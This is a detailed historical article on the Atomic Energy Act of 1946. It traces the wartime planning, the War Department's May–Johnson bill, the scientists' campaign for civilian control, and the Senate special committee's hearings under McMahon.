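# Civilian control of atomic energy and the Atomic Energy Act of 1946

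## The wartime bomb project and the first plans for peacetime control

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 transferred the United States' atomic plants, materials, weapons and secrets from the Army to a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). President Harry S. Truman signed it on 1 August 1946, 360 days after the United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima, and the AEC took over on 1 January 1947. Many people call it the McMahon Act, after Senator Brien McMahon of Connecticut, whose bill beat the War Department's rival May–Johnson bill. McMahon's supporters campaigned for "civilian control", which broadly means that officials who are not serving military officers hold authority over the atomic programme, though in 1945 and 1946 people disagreed about what it required.

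Congress took only 360 days after the bombing of Hiroshima to settle who would own atomic technology and who could know about it, but planning had begun earlier. Officials wrote the first proposal for a law in July 1944, two years before Truman signed one, when almost nobody outside the bomb project knew about the work. Governments took decades to agree on international control. This sequence of national law first and treaties long after invites comparison with other technologies, including artificial intelligence (AI).

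### Fission and the plants it required

Atomic bombs and nuclear power stations both get their energy from fission, the splitting of atomic nuclei. When a neutron, an uncharged particle found in the nuclei of atoms, strikes a uranium nucleus, the nucleus may split into two lighter ones. This releases a great deal of energy and usually two more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. Power station operators keep this chain reaction steady to produce heat, while in a bomb it grows unchecked and causes an explosion. Uranium has several isotopes, forms that differ only in their number of neutrons. According to *The Manhattan Project*, Gosling's (2010) history for the US Department of Energy, American physicists had shown by March 1940 that uranium-235 is the isotope that fissions with slow neutrons. Only about one in 140 atoms of natural uranium is uranium-235. Nearly all the rest are uranium-238,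 which cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction.

Uranium-235 and uranium-238 behave alike in chemical reactions, so chemists could not separate them by chemical means. Engineers had to use the weight difference of about one per cent, repeating the process many times until the share of uranium-235 was high enough to produce what is called enriched uranium. The second route was to make plutonium, which also fissions readily and forms when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons inside a "pile", the early word for a reactor. Chemists can separate plutonium from uranium because it is a different element, but this route requires large reactors and heavily shielded plants to process the radioactive fuel. Either route took an industrial complex to produce enough material for one bomb. Control of the plants therefore meant control of the material needed for both weapons and power.

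### What the Army held in August 1945

In August 1945 those plants belonged to the Manhattan Project, the secret US Army programme that General Leslie Groves had run since 1942. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, the project enriched uranium by three different methods and operated a pilot pile. At Hanford in Washington State, it ran the large piles that made plutonium. Physicists at the University of Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory, the "Met Lab", had done much of the research behind the piles. The bombs came from the laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico. *Manhattan*, the Army's official history (Jones 1985), describes Los Alamos as having become a weapon assembly and test plant by the end of the war. The Army also built and managed towns for the workers at all three sites. In his announcement of 6 August 1945, Truman put the cost at two billion dollars. He said that 125,000 people had worked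 on the project at the peak of construction and that more than 65,000 were still running the plants.

Most of the bomb project's workers were employed by private contractors. Du Pont built and operated Hanford, Tennessee Eastman and Union Carbide ran the main uranium plants, and the University of California managed Los Alamos. The government owned the land, the factories, and the uranium and plutonium inside them, and it generally secured the rights to inventions from the work, so no company had an atomic business of its own for Congress to regulate or buy out.

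Even the Army lacked a full list of what it owned. In July 1945, Groves warned the Interim Committee, a secret group advising the War Department on postwar law, that he could not produce a "complete" inventory within the three months its draft bill allowed.

Atomic information was harder for the American government to own than a factory, because its allies also had a claim to it. Britain made important theoretical contributions early in the war and then, as Gosling recounts, sent scientists to every Manhattan Project facility. The American, British and Canadian governments had also agreed to share nuclear technology after the war. Few members of Congress knew of these promises, and a law that kept American atomic information secret was likely to break them.

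### Planning before Hiroshima

Groves disliked spending project money on anything beyond winning the war, so much of the early thinking about peacetime came from scientists. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* dates the start of serious planning to July 1944 and a paper by Met Lab scientists, the "Prospectus on Nucleonics". ("Nucleonics" was their word for the whole field of nuclear science and industry.) The "Prospectus" set out a research programme and called for an international organisation to prevent nuclear conflict. In August the Military Policy Committee, the small board that supervised Groves, turned to a second group, made up of the physicist Richard Tolman as head, Warren Lewis, Henry Smyth and Rear Admiral Earle Mills. This group considered the narrower question of how the government could keep a vigorous programme going. It recommended a peacetime version of the Office of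 Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), the wartime agency that paid universities and companies to do military research.

Both groups assumed that the government would pay for and direct peacetime atomic work, whether military, scientific or industrial. Neither group drafted legislation. Vannevar Bush, who headed the OSRD, James Conant, the president of Harvard, and their colleague Irvin Stewart produced a proposal for domestic legislation in July 1944. Conant passed it to the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, in September.

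Atomic Archive reports that on 19 September 1944 Bush and Conant also urged Stimson to release selected information about the bomb, arguing that a free country could not keep such a secret for long. President Roosevelt and Winston Churchill, meeting at Hyde Park that month, had just rejected the Danish physicist Niels Bohr's plea for full publicity and international cooperation, and had signed a note promising to continue joint British and American research. When Bush learned of the note, he argued that leaving the Soviet Union out might lead to an arms race among the victors.

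In his *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (1945), dated 23 April, Groves wrote that if the United States continued to lead in atomic weapons, "its future will be much safer". He expected each bomb to equal between 5,000 and 20,000 tons of TNT, and perhaps 100,000 tons in time. Seven weeks later, a group of scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago argued in their *Report of the Committee on Political and Social Problems* (1945), better known as the Franck Report, that nobody could propose a postwar organisation for nucleonics without discussing politics, since the bomb's power as a political weapon was the only reason to treat the field differently from the rest of physics.

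In May 1945 Stimson, with Truman's approval, created the Interim Committee, so named because it was to advise on atomic policy until Congress set up a permanent body. He chaired it. The other seven members were Bush, Conant, the physicist Karl Compton, the future Secretary of State James Byrnes, one official each from the Navy and the State Department, and George Harrison, an insurance executive who was assisting Stimson. Historians remember the committee mainly for its advice on 1 June to use the bomb against Japan without warning. Later that month its members asked Harrison to prepare a bill. He gave the drafting to Kenneth Royall, a brigadier general and lawyer in the War Department, and William Marbury, a Baltimore attorney whom the department had brought in.

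### The Royall–Marbury draft

Royall and Marbury started from the Bush, Conant and Stewart proposal, which they modified "in important ways", according to the reference publisher EBSCO. They modelled the new organisation on the Manhattan Project. A nine-member commission of five civilians, two Army officers and two Navy officers would lead it. The commissioners would serve part-time for indefinite terms, and the President would have only limited power to remove them. Four boards of technically qualified members would advise them on military applications, industrial uses, research and medicine. A full-time administrator and a deputy would do the daily work. The commission could acquire property, run plants, conduct research, regulate every form of atomic energy, and set its own rules on security and audit.

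Many later accounts of these drafts rest on *The New World* (Hewlett and Anderson, 1962), the AEC's official history. Richard Hewlett was the agency's chief historian and worked from classified files, but by his own account AEC officials could modify what he wrote. The committee's surviving minutes are therefore useful. They cover the morning of 19 July 1945, when members went through the draft, three days after the first test explosion in New Mexico and eighteen days before Hiroshima. Only four of the eight members attended: Bush, Conant, Compton and Harrison. Groves, Royall and Marbury joined them.

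The two lawyers wanted experts to govern atomic energy with minimal political interference, and most of their design served that aim. The members present agreed, for example, that commissioners should receive a daily fee instead of a salary, because salaried posts would be "susceptible to political pressure". The administrator would earn about $15,000 a year and the deputy about $12,000. Bush wanted the commission to hire scientific, technical and legal staff outside the ordinary civil service rules. The members also borrowed an arrangement from the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal power and development corporation. The commission would be subject to government audit, but it could exempt some spending from detailed accounting by certifying that the spending was necessary in the national interest.

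There was a reasonable case for this arrangement in July 1945. The subject was new, very few people understood it, and because of secrecy almost none of them were in Congress. A commission that changed with every election might also have struggled to run factories that took years to build. But the provisions that kept out party politics would also have excluded the President, and they left nine part-time commissioners to oversee a full-time administrator. Groves asked that the administrator work under general rules and not have to seek the commission's approval for individual decisions. Although the commissioners would formally have been in charge, the administrator would probably have held most of the power.

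The meeting divided over whether officers should sit on the commission. Bush and Conant wanted only civilians. Other scientists shared their concern, and a history from the National Academies Press lists control of atomic energy by a nonmilitary agency among the postwar concerns of the National Academy of Sciences. According to the Interim Committee minutes, Royall defended strong military representation, arguing that the military side of the field outweighed the rest and that Congress would probably act faster if the commission's membership reflected this. His prediction about Congress proved poor, since the military's place in the bill became a main target for the bill's opponents that autumn. Harrison thought that a military board would protect the services well enough, provided that the President could hand the whole field to them in war or a threatened emergency. Groves suggested that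 some members should have military experience without representing the Army or Navy.

Nobody at the meeting asked for the Army to keep the programme. Judging by the minutes, the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* seems to overstate the case when it describes the draft as an attempt to secure military control "long after the war ended". Royall wanted four of the nine seats for serving officers, partly for tactical reasons. Still, critics could worry without suspecting a plot, because under his draft those officers would have needed only one civilian vote for a majority on a body that the President could not easily dismiss.

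The scientists pushed to loosen the bill's provisions on research and secrecy. Conant disliked the sweeping powers the commission would have over university laboratories. He accepted that the government must control the material, but he wanted a measurable threshold below which universities could experiment freely. Compton suggested defining it by the amount of energy released, and the members agreed that the bill should require the commission to set such a threshold. Bush wanted the law to say that the commission would normally leave basic research to the universities. Otherwise, he said, it would conflict with his plan for a national research foundation, which Senator Warren Magnuson was introducing that day. Bush also found the censorship clauses too broad and proposed that the law permit any publication that did not endanger national security. The others generally agreed, because they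 thought too much secrecy might make the United States lose its lead. They favored tighter control over patents, however, and would have let the commission keep inventions secret or block a patent altogether.

Two Army lieutenants then redrafted the bill to reflect the discussion. Until August, secrecy had kept Royall and Marbury from consulting most of the government. After Hiroshima, they could take the text to the Attorney General and the Army's chief legal officer, and by the end of the month it had gone to Truman so that the affected agencies could comment.

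Only the State Department objected. Its officials were still trying to work out an international agreement on atomic energy and did not want a domestic law to come first. A statute that fixed who owned the material and what counted as secret would limit what American negotiators could later offer. Atomic Archive, in a shorter account, says simply that the affected agencies approved the draft, which suggests that the objection caused little delay.

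The Interim Committee had in effect already chosen on 19 July 1945 to take up domestic legislation before international control. That morning Bush and Conant had put forward a tentative memorandum on international control through the United Nations. The members, including Bush and Conant, agreed to defer it until after the Potsdam Conference, when the whole committee could attend. They then spent much of the meeting on the domestic bill. Marbury told them that the bill need not spell out any powers to make international agreements, because these would follow automatically from the law. Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced the bill in Congress on 3 October 1945, with no international agreement in place.

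## The May–Johnson bill and the campaign that stopped it, August to December 1945

Congress took up atomic energy before the War Department's bill arrived. *Use of Atomic Energy* (1945), a short report in New Zealand's Evening Post, lists what happened in Washington in early September. Truman promised Congress recommendations on atomic policy. Senator Arthur Vandenberg, a Michigan Republican, proposed a joint committee of six senators and six representatives to investigate the bomb and its control. McMahon introduced a bill that would have placed atomic energy under the federal government and banned private exploitation. People therefore agreed from the start that the government should own the plants. They argued that autumn about which officials would run them, who could dismiss those officials, and how much scientists could study and publish without permission.

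### Truman's message and the bill's provisions

On 3 October, the day May and Johnson introduced their bill, Truman sent Congress a special message on atomic energy, in which he called a domestic policy "the first and most urgent step" (Truman Library, 1945). He wanted to move quickly partly because, he wrote, many of the people who ran the plants and laboratories were getting ready to return to their old work, often out of uncertainty about what the government would do next.

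Truman asked for an Atomic Energy Commission whose members he would appoint with the Senate's consent. It would take over all the government's atomic plants, ores and stockpiles. It could acquire more minerals and land, by compulsory purchase if necessary, and could buy property abroad. Nobody could produce, use, import or export the materials except on the commission's terms. The commission would also write security rules, with penalties for breaking them. Truman admitted that these measures "may seem drastic and far reaching". He also wanted the commission to interfere as little as possible with private research and business, and to license its property so as to prevent monopoly.

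The rest of the message concerned other countries. Truman wrote that nearly all scientists agreed that the essential theory behind the bomb was already widely known. He proposed talks with Britain and Canada, and then with other nations, but he wanted Congress to pass the domestic law promptly regardless of how those talks went. This in effect overruled the State Department, which had objected that summer to putting a domestic law first.

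Truman did not name the May–Johnson bill in his message to Congress or say whether serving officers could sit on the commission. He did not clarify the military's role at his press conference that afternoon. According to the transcript, the Truman Library's *The President's News Conference* (1945), he said the domestic part of the message dealt with peacetime uses and that control for wartime use would come later, although he had just asked Congress to let the commission conduct military research. Reporters asked two questions about atomic matters, one on his recent talk with the Canadian prime minister and one on mineral lands, but none about who would run the programme.

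The May–Johnson bill followed the outline of the Royall–Marbury draft, with nine part-time commissioners above a full-time Administrator and Deputy Administrator. According to the National WWII Museum, the commission would have "sole custody" of raw materials, plants, equipment, technical information and patents, along with all contracts for producing fissionable materials, which can sustain a chain reaction. The museum says the drafters meant civilians to fill the two full-time posts, but military officers could hold them in some circumstances, such as a security threat declared by the President.

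Accounts differ on the maximum penalty for breaching the commission's security rules. Atomic Archive gives ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine. The National WWII Museum gives the same fine but five years. The science writer Daniel Garisto, writing for the American Physical Society, gives ten years but a $10,000 fine. Ten years and $100,000 are the likeliest figures, since two of the three accounts support each. A $100,000 fine would have been more than six times the yearly salary the Interim Committee had in mind for the Administrator. A university physicist could not have paid it, and even a $10,000 fine would have ruined most.

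### A one-day hearing and a stalled Senate

In the House, the bill went to the Military Affairs Committee, which May chaired. He allowed only one day of public hearings, on 9 October, six days after introducing the bill. Robert Patterson, who had succeeded Stimson as Secretary of War, urged the members to move quickly. According to the caption of a press photograph in the Truman Library, he told them that atomic energy was too big for any one government agency and that the War Department wanted to give up its responsibility for it.

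Groves, Bush and Conant also defended the bill. They argued that the commission needed sweeping powers because only government control could prevent the misuse of atomic energy. Bush added that in a "nationalistic world" every people would try to match a power as great as this one, so the United States had to stay strong and needed a suitable law at home. Isaiah Bowman, the president of Johns Hopkins University, warned that only "the military phase" of the war was over. Groves later defended the part-time commission as well. Atomic Archive reports that he thought part-time work could attract more eminent commissioners.

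These were good arguments for a powerful government agency, but the witnesses made a weaker case for this particular bill. The danger of misuse did not justify letting a military officer run the agency or making it hard for the President to dismiss the people in charge. Bush and Conant had themselves argued in July for an all-civilian commission.

The bill had already run into trouble in the Senate. The Congressional Record (1945) for 3 October shows that twelve other new bills and a joint resolution went to committees, while Johnson's bill, S. 1463, was "ordered to lie on the table", so no committee had charge of it. Vandenberg probably brought this about through what Atomic Archive calls a "parliamentary maneuver". He had proposed a joint committee to study the whole subject, and he presumably did not want the Senate's Military Affairs Committee to settle it first. His joint committee was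 never formed, but on 22 October the Senate agreed to create its own special committee, and the Congressional Record lists McMahon at the head of its members.

Scientists did much to defeat the May–Johnson bill and often get the credit for it, but the Senate had set the bill aside on its first day there, before their campaign began. If Johnson's bill had gone straight to a friendly committee with a hearing as short as May's, the scientists might have had little time to organise.

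### Why many scientists objected

The single day of hearings did much to provoke the scientists. The critics included the physicist Edward Condon, the Nobel Prize-winning chemist Harold Urey, and Leo Szilard, a physicist who had been one of the first to see that a bomb was possible. They called the hearing a "shocking abuse of legislative discretion". Szilard and others went to Washington to meet members of Congress, and May agreed to a second day on 18 October. The two days of hearings fill 141 printed pages (House Military Affairs Committee, 1945).

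Szilard testified on the second day with Herbert Anderson, a physicist from the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago. They told the committee that the bill was too strict and would keep young scientists out of the field. Szilard also presented a petition from scientists at Chicago and Oak Ridge. Its signers objected that neither the commission nor the Administrator would answer to the President "or any other authority" for the rules they made and enforced. Both could also use those rules to hide their decisions, which would leave them "virtually immune from outside criticism or review".

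The scientists had noticed that the bill's secrecy clauses could shield the commission from scrutiny as well as protect information about the bomb. Newspapers, courts and congressional committees can hold an ordinary agency to account when it treats people badly. They would have had less power over a commission that could classify its own conduct, and a scientist who exposed a bad decision might have gone to prison.

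Scientists from Chicago, Oak Ridge, Los Alamos and other laboratories also complained that the bill directed the commission to promote the general welfare and the advancement of science but provided no means of making it do so. Truman's request that the commission interfere as little as possible with private research was equally unenforceable.

Their fear of secrecy came partly from experience. During the war, Groves had practised compartmentation, telling each scientist only what his task required. Szilard later told senators that the policy had delayed the bomb by eighteen months because scientists could not put "2 and 2" together, according to the newspaper report *Army, Navy Shape Bomb Test at Sea*. He had quarrelled with the Army for years and was not a neutral judge of its methods, and his figure could not be verified. Still, scientists who had accepted such rules in wartime had good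 reason to ask whether a peacetime agency modelled on the Manhattan Project would keep them.

Opponents of the bill also worried about its effect abroad. If the United States treated atomic science as a military secret, other governments might conclude that it intended to keep the bomb for itself. TIME reported that Urey went further than most and favoured a worldwide ban on making atomic weapons. Representative Helen Gahagan Douglas of California said, "This bill affects our relations with every nation in the world." Bush had instead concluded from the same rivalry between nations that the United States should secure its own position first. In October 1945, neither side had much evidence of how other governments would react.

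### Why Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence accepted it

Three of the project's best-known physicists did not join the protest at first. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos; Enrico Fermi, who had built the first nuclear reactor; and Ernest Lawrence, who had developed a method for enriching uranium, all found the bill acceptable, though with "some misgivings", according to Atomic Archive.

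Their position in the project probably influenced their view of the bill. All three belonged to the Scientific Panel that advised the Interim Committee, and in July Bush and Conant had proposed asking the panel to study future research in detail. They knew the men behind the bill and could expect those men to consult them again. Younger physicists at Oak Ridge had no such assurance and had to judge the proposed commission by the powers the bill gave it. The senior scientists also had laboratories to keep together, and Truman had warned that staff were leaving while Congress delayed, so they may well have preferred a flawed law in October to a good one the following summer.

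Fermi accepted the bill but still opposed close control of research. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Atomic Energy Commission* (2016) quotes him as saying that scientists were not refusing to work for the government but were unable to. "Unless research is free and outside of control", he said, the country would lose its scientific lead. He agreed with the petitioners on that point, but seems to have differed from them over whether this bill, administered by sensible commissioners, would leave research free enough.

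### How the scientists organised

American scientists had little experience of politics, although some had joined the American Association of Scientific Workers, which was close to a trade union and opened its first chapter in Boston in 1938. It split after the Soviet Union signed its pact with Nazi Germany. The Army then did more to organise scientists than the association had, because gathering them at Chicago, Oak Ridge, Los Alamos and Hanford created a network of people who knew one another, shared a grievance and could reach each other quickly.

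According to Garisto, scientists in Chicago sent telegrams to Los Alamos, and those at Oak Ridge telephoned colleagues in New York. Scientists at the main sites formed local associations, including the Atomic Scientists of Chicago and the Association of Oak Ridge Scientists. The debate was hardest at Los Alamos, where many people were loyal to Oppenheimer, who supported the bill. On 16 October the physicist Willy Higinbotham wrote from there to the Chicago group, "There is no unanimity of opinion here yet." By the end of October, however, scientists at Los Alamos and the other three large sites had arranged for delegates to go to Washington and see senators three times a week.

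In November the local groups formed the Federation of Atomic Scientists, which later became the Federation of American Scientists. It had a small office in Washington and one secretary. Visiting scientists dined with politicians and explained fission and their objections to the bill. Their slogan was "No secret; no defense; world control!" They meant that other countries would soon learn how to build a bomb, that no defence against one existed, and that therefore only an international arrangement could provide safety. The slogan did not mention military officers serving on a commission, and for many of these scientists the domestic bill was one part of a larger campaign for international control.

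The Chicago group also needed legal help and turned to Edward Levi, a law professor at the University of Chicago. He argued that the government could not support a bill that "would constitute a judgement as to how research can be best carried out". He objected to more than the severity of the penalties. The commission would have decided, through its licences, contracts and security rules, which questions physicists could study and how, and Levi did not think a government should make that choice for them.

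TIME's *The Atomic Age* reported that some scientists in the movement talked of breaking the Army's security rules to force a showdown. It portrayed them as "the world's guilty men", appalled by what they had made. Guilt did motivate some of them, but the magazine left out their professional interest in the outcome. They wanted to publish their results, choose their own research problems and work with foreign colleagues, and a law restricting this would have harmed their careers as well as their hopes for peace.

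Other organisations joined them, including the League of Women Voters, the General Federation of Women's Clubs, the Farm Bureau, the Veterans of Foreign Wars and the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a federation of trade unions. Supporters also created an Emergency Conference for the Civilian Control of Atomic Energy. The National WWII Museum lists these allies but does not date their support, and some of it may have come during the later fight over McMahon's bill. These groups had voters in every congressional district, which the few thousand physicists and chemists did not have on their own.

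In *Scientists in Politics* (1968), the historian Donald Strickland called the campaign "the first large confrontation of scientists and politicians in American history". Protests soon flooded the House Military Affairs Committee, which began to overhaul the bill. The committee sent the revised bill, H.R. 4566, to the full House with a favourable report, *Atomic power. Atomic energy act of 1945* (1945), to which some members added minority views. The bill appears to have gone no further in the House, although the National WWII Museum says that it "sailed through the House".

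### What "military control" meant

Under the bill, a President could have appointed nine civilians to the commission, and a civilian could have served as Administrator. Patterson had told the House committee that the War Department wanted to be rid of the atomic plants. TIME reported that when Groves later appeared before the Senate's special committee, he said the country should go on making bombs "under complete governmental control", without specifying military control.

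The critics had a sounder case about what the bill made possible. As in the Royall–Marbury draft, the full-time Administrator would probably have held most of the power. A general in that post could have run the plants and laboratories day to day, much as Groves had during the war. The President could not easily have replaced the commissioners who were supposed to supervise the Administrator, and the secrecy rules would have kept most of Congress and the public from learning what had gone wrong. Each provision could be defended on its own, but together they would have given one officer a great deal of power with very little supervision.

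"Civilian control" usually means that elected leaders and the officials they appoint have authority over the armed forces. By that standard, banning officers from the top posts would have solved only part of the problem, because elected leaders would still have lacked control over a commission of nine civilians whom the President could not easily dismiss. The petitioners from Chicago and Oak Ridge understood this, since they objected to the commission's independence from the President regardless of who sat on it.

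A ban on officers would not have made research freer either. Civilian commissioners could have enforced the same secrecy rules, sought the same prison sentences and restricted the same university laboratories, so Levi's objection would have applied to them too. Many scientists used "military control" to mean the whole wartime system of guards, censorship and compartmentation. That system did come from the military, but a civilian agency could have inherited it.

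The slogan therefore combined at least three demands that Congress could have granted separately: civilians in the top posts, a commission that answered to the President, and freedom for research. This made it politically useful, because it could attract both senators who objected to generals running a civilian industry and physicists who objected to censorship, even if they cared little about the other demands. It also carried a risk for the scientists, because politicians could satisfy the most popular demand by keeping officers out of the top posts and still leave the secrecy in place.

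### Why Truman withdrew his support

According to Garisto, Truman withdrew his support for the bill before the end of November. Outside pressure was one reason. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* explains that Congress, and eventually Truman, rejected the bill because it gave the military too much power, an argument the scientists had pushed hard.

The bill also had critics inside the administration. John Snyder, head of the Office of War Mobilization and Reconversion, which managed the return to a peacetime economy, gave Truman an analysis of its faults. He objected that it did not emphasise research into peaceful uses, and advised that a good bill would rest on scientific ideas and expertise. His criticism was harder to dismiss than a petition from scientists in Chicago because he was a senior official with no stake in a laboratory.

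The War Department may have made matters worse by hurrying. The National WWII Museum reports that neither the Bureau of the Budget, which reviewed departments' proposals for the President, nor any other agency approved the bill before it reached Congress. Atomic Archive reports that the agencies approved the earlier draft. These accounts could both be true if the agencies never formally cleared the version that May and Johnson introduced. Even minor proposals routinely went through this clearance. On the day Johnson's bill arrived, the Senate also received a bill to set the salary of the Interior Department's chief lawyer at $10,000, with a letter confirming that the Budget Bureau had no objection. If the War Department did skip this step for a bill covering a two-billion-dollar enterprise, it missed an early chance to learn what the rest of the government disliked.

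Truman also had his own reason to oppose the bill, which would have created one of the most powerful agencies in the government and made its leaders hard for him to dismiss. Any President might have disliked that once someone pointed it out, regardless of his views on the military. Truman's message of 3 October had asked only for the power to appoint the commissioners, and he may not have looked closely at the limits on removing them when he sent it.

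Truman could change sides without disowning his October message to Congress, because he had endorsed principles in it without naming the bill. When he wrote to McMahon on 1 February 1946 with his views on the rival bill, he began his account by reminding McMahon of what he had asked Congress for in October (Truman Library, 1946).

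## How the Senate's special committee learned about atomic energy

Few senators knew anything about atomic energy when Johnson's bill reached them in October 1945, and the Senate had no committee for the subject. A War Department bill would normally have gone to the Military Affairs Committee, whose members were used to relying on the Army's advice. After Vandenberg's plan for a joint committee failed, McMahon persuaded the Senate to create a special committee of its own, as Atomic Archive recounts in *The McMahon Bill*.

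According to *U.S. Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy records, 1945-1946*, an archival catalogue from the American Institute of Physics, the Senate told eleven members to make a "full, complete, and continuing study" of the development, use and control of atomic energy. The six Democrats were McMahon, Richard Russell, Edwin Johnson, Tom Connally, Harry Byrd and Millard Tydings. The five Republicans were Vandenberg, Warren Austin, Eugene Millikin, Bourke Hickenlooper and Thomas Hart, a retired admiral. The members were not chosen to please the scientists, who were fighting the bill Johnson had introduced. Several of the others were conservatives who respected the Army.

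Eight of the members had served longer than McMahon, who was 42 and had been in the Senate for less than ten months. By custom, however, the senator who proposed a special committee usually chaired it, and no senior colleague could claim atomic energy as his field. McMahon knew little physics, but he had run the Justice Department's Criminal Division, and he questioned witnesses like a prosecutor.

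### Lessons, a trip to Oak Ridge and public hearings

The committee took on Condon as its scientific adviser and James R. Newman, a lawyer, as special assistant. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the Army's public account of the wartime project, lists Condon as a member of the S-1 Section, a group of scientists who oversaw early research on uranium. Condon, the senators' main guide to the physics, had already campaigned against the May–Johnson bill.

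The senators had informal physics lessons and visited Oak Ridge before the public hearings began. Groves showed them how chemists converted uranium from one compound to another. At Oak Ridge they saw the two big uranium plants and the pilot pile, where someone borrowed a dime from Hickenlooper and made it radioactive. Hickenlooper later asked whether he could safely keep such a dime in his pocket, and Groves answered, "I wouldn't carry it." During the visit, Johnson noticed that a detector "went completely crazy" when the dime came near but did not react to an intensely radioactive source twelve feet away, because a concrete wall stood between them. He concluded that international inspectors would find it very hard to detect secret atomic work.

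The Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy (1945) published its general hearings in five parts totaling 573 pages. Most of the hearings took place between 27 November and 20 December 1945, with two further days in January and February. May's committee in the House had spent two days on the whole subject. All eleven senators attended the second day of Groves's testimony on 29 November, but only six came a week later to hear Philip Morrison, a physicist who had helped assemble the bombs in the Pacific and then inspected Hiroshima.

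Groves gave the senators a practical reason to hurry. The project was still running on war appropriations, which would expire on 1 July 1946, and he had not prepared a new budget because he had hoped another agency would do it. He said the government could not close the plants and wait either, because nobody had ever shut down a plant like Hanford or knew which parts would work again afterwards.

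### How long the American monopoly would last

Groves told the committee that another country would need 15 to 20 years to build a bomb in complete secrecy. With a great deal of help from the United States, Britain and Switzerland (which made precision machinery), it might need five to seven years. He based these estimates more on industry than on physics, because he thought other countries could learn the basic science in about two years but would then have to build and run the plants. Du Pont had used more than 10,000 subcontractors at Hanford. At least half of what they supplied required special know-how, some of which had taken American firms more than 18 months to acquire.

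When McMahon pressed Groves on how much he knew about factories abroad, Groves conceded that his estimate was a guess, according to the transcript of the Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy. He added that it might be too low and that the true figure could be 40 or 50 years. On 11 December, he told a public meeting that the bomb was a problem for "our grandchildren", according to a contemporary analysis in an archive kept by ICAAD, a human rights group.

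Irving Langmuir, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist at General Electric who had visited the Soviet Union that summer, gave a much shorter estimate. He testified that in an arms race the Soviet Union would produce its first bombs in about three years and might then accumulate them faster than the United States, according to Papers Past's *Atomic Race*, a New Zealand newspaper report. TIME's *Science* reported that he scoffed at Groves's forecast, which the magazine gave as 20 to 60 years, a wider range than in the transcript. Szilard also thought the Soviet Union would have the advantage. He estimated that the United States would need ten years and $20 billion a year to disperse its industry and population, while the Soviet Union would need only two or three years, *Army, Navy Shape Bomb Test at Sea* reported.

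The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, three years and nine months after Groves testified. Langmuir's predicted date was close, although the American stockpile stayed far larger than the Soviet one throughout the 1950s. Even Groves's estimate for a country with generous foreign help was too long. His longer estimate assumed that a country would work in isolation, but Soviet spies obtained American bomb designs. They could not, however, supply the machine tools and experienced managers that he considered decisive. Groves also said that he knew of no country making a determined effort, although Stalin had ordered one in August 1945.

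Groves had another reason for confidence. *Notes for Chapter Nine*, a historian's notes from *Brotherhood of the Bomb*, describes a monopoly of raw materials as central to his plan for lasting American supremacy. When Hart asked about raw materials, Groves declined to answer in an open hearing. McMahon could show that the estimate was a guess, but he could not publicly examine the assumption of a monopoly behind it. That assumption also proved wrong, because the Soviet Union found enough uranium in its own territory and in eastern Europe.

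TIME reported that Samuel Goudsmit, who had led an American scientific intelligence mission to Germany, told a Senate hearing that leading German physicists had thought atomic weapons were "a hundred years away" and believed the Allies were even further behind.

### The Smyth Report and the "secret"

Scientists often told the committee that the United States had no secret to keep, and Groves partly agreed. He did not think the bomb depended on a formula that a spy could memorise. The hard part had been making the material, and he said nobody could teach the running of the production plants in half an hour, the way a family could pass on its recipe for bitters. The costs he submitted support this. Hanford and the two largest uranium plants cost about $1.25 billion, including research and housing at Hanford, while Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb, cost $60 million. Groves and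 the scientists disagreed mainly about how quickly other countries could develop the same industrial skills.

The Army had already published much of the science in the Smyth Report, written by the Princeton physicist Henry Smyth and released within days of the bombing of Nagasaki in August 1945. According to FAS's *Security Classification of Information*, Groves ordered rules on what the report could disclose, Smyth and Tolman wrote them, and Conant approved them. Senators could read this account of the project without a security clearance and quote it in public, and witnesses could use it as a rough guide to what they could safely discuss.

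McMahon told Groves he had understood that the report contained the fundamental science, and asked why other countries would then need two years to learn it. Groves replied that the report covered only what people already knew or could easily deduce, and that the general principles had been known since 1939. He also acknowledged that the choice between methods mattered less now that everyone knew the Americans had succeeded. This left technical details and manufacturing skill as the main things to protect. Secrecy could delay other countries, but it could not stop them from doing their own research.

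The committee and Groves clashed over information the Smyth Report left out. In the public sessions he declined to explain how hot the explosion became, how the bombs were built, or why building only one kind of plant would have taken longer than building several. He also refused to say in public whether any country had promised not to make a bomb or help others make one. A full answer might have exposed the wartime agreements with Britain and Canada. Groves warned the reporters behind him that a refusal to answer did not mean there was anything to find.

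The senators disagreed about how much they should ask. Connally disliked even discussing which countries had the industry to help build a bomb, in case it offended those countries. Millikin objected to "smothering simple, open facts". Hickenlooper trusted Groves to withhold anything dangerous. The committee did hold closed sessions, whose transcripts AIP lists among its records, but McMahon seems to have remained unaware of how many bombs the United States had. In November he asked Groves what use 10,000 bombs would be if an enemy had hidden its own in American cities. According to Brotherhood of the Bomb, he later claimed that there were "exactly two bombs in the locker" when the AEC took over in 1947.

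Because of secrecy, the committee also relied on the Army to check what other witnesses told it. After Szilard testified on 10 December that the Army's rules had delayed the bomb, McMahon suggested that an Army captain in the room send General Groves the transcript in case he wanted to reply. The senators left some of Szilard's other points for a closed session.

### Which peaceful uses were near

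Groves hoped for and expected peaceful uses of atomic energy but said, "We do not know yet." Morrison predicted that atomic power plants would come soon but did not expect atomic cars. Szilard made the boldest claims. He calculated that 20 tons of plutonium a year could supply as much power as the United States had been able to produce annually before the war. He thought atomic power would matter little for perhaps ten years, then become important quite suddenly and cost less than coal. He also suggested that the government could build atomic plants to electrify the railways when a depression threatened.

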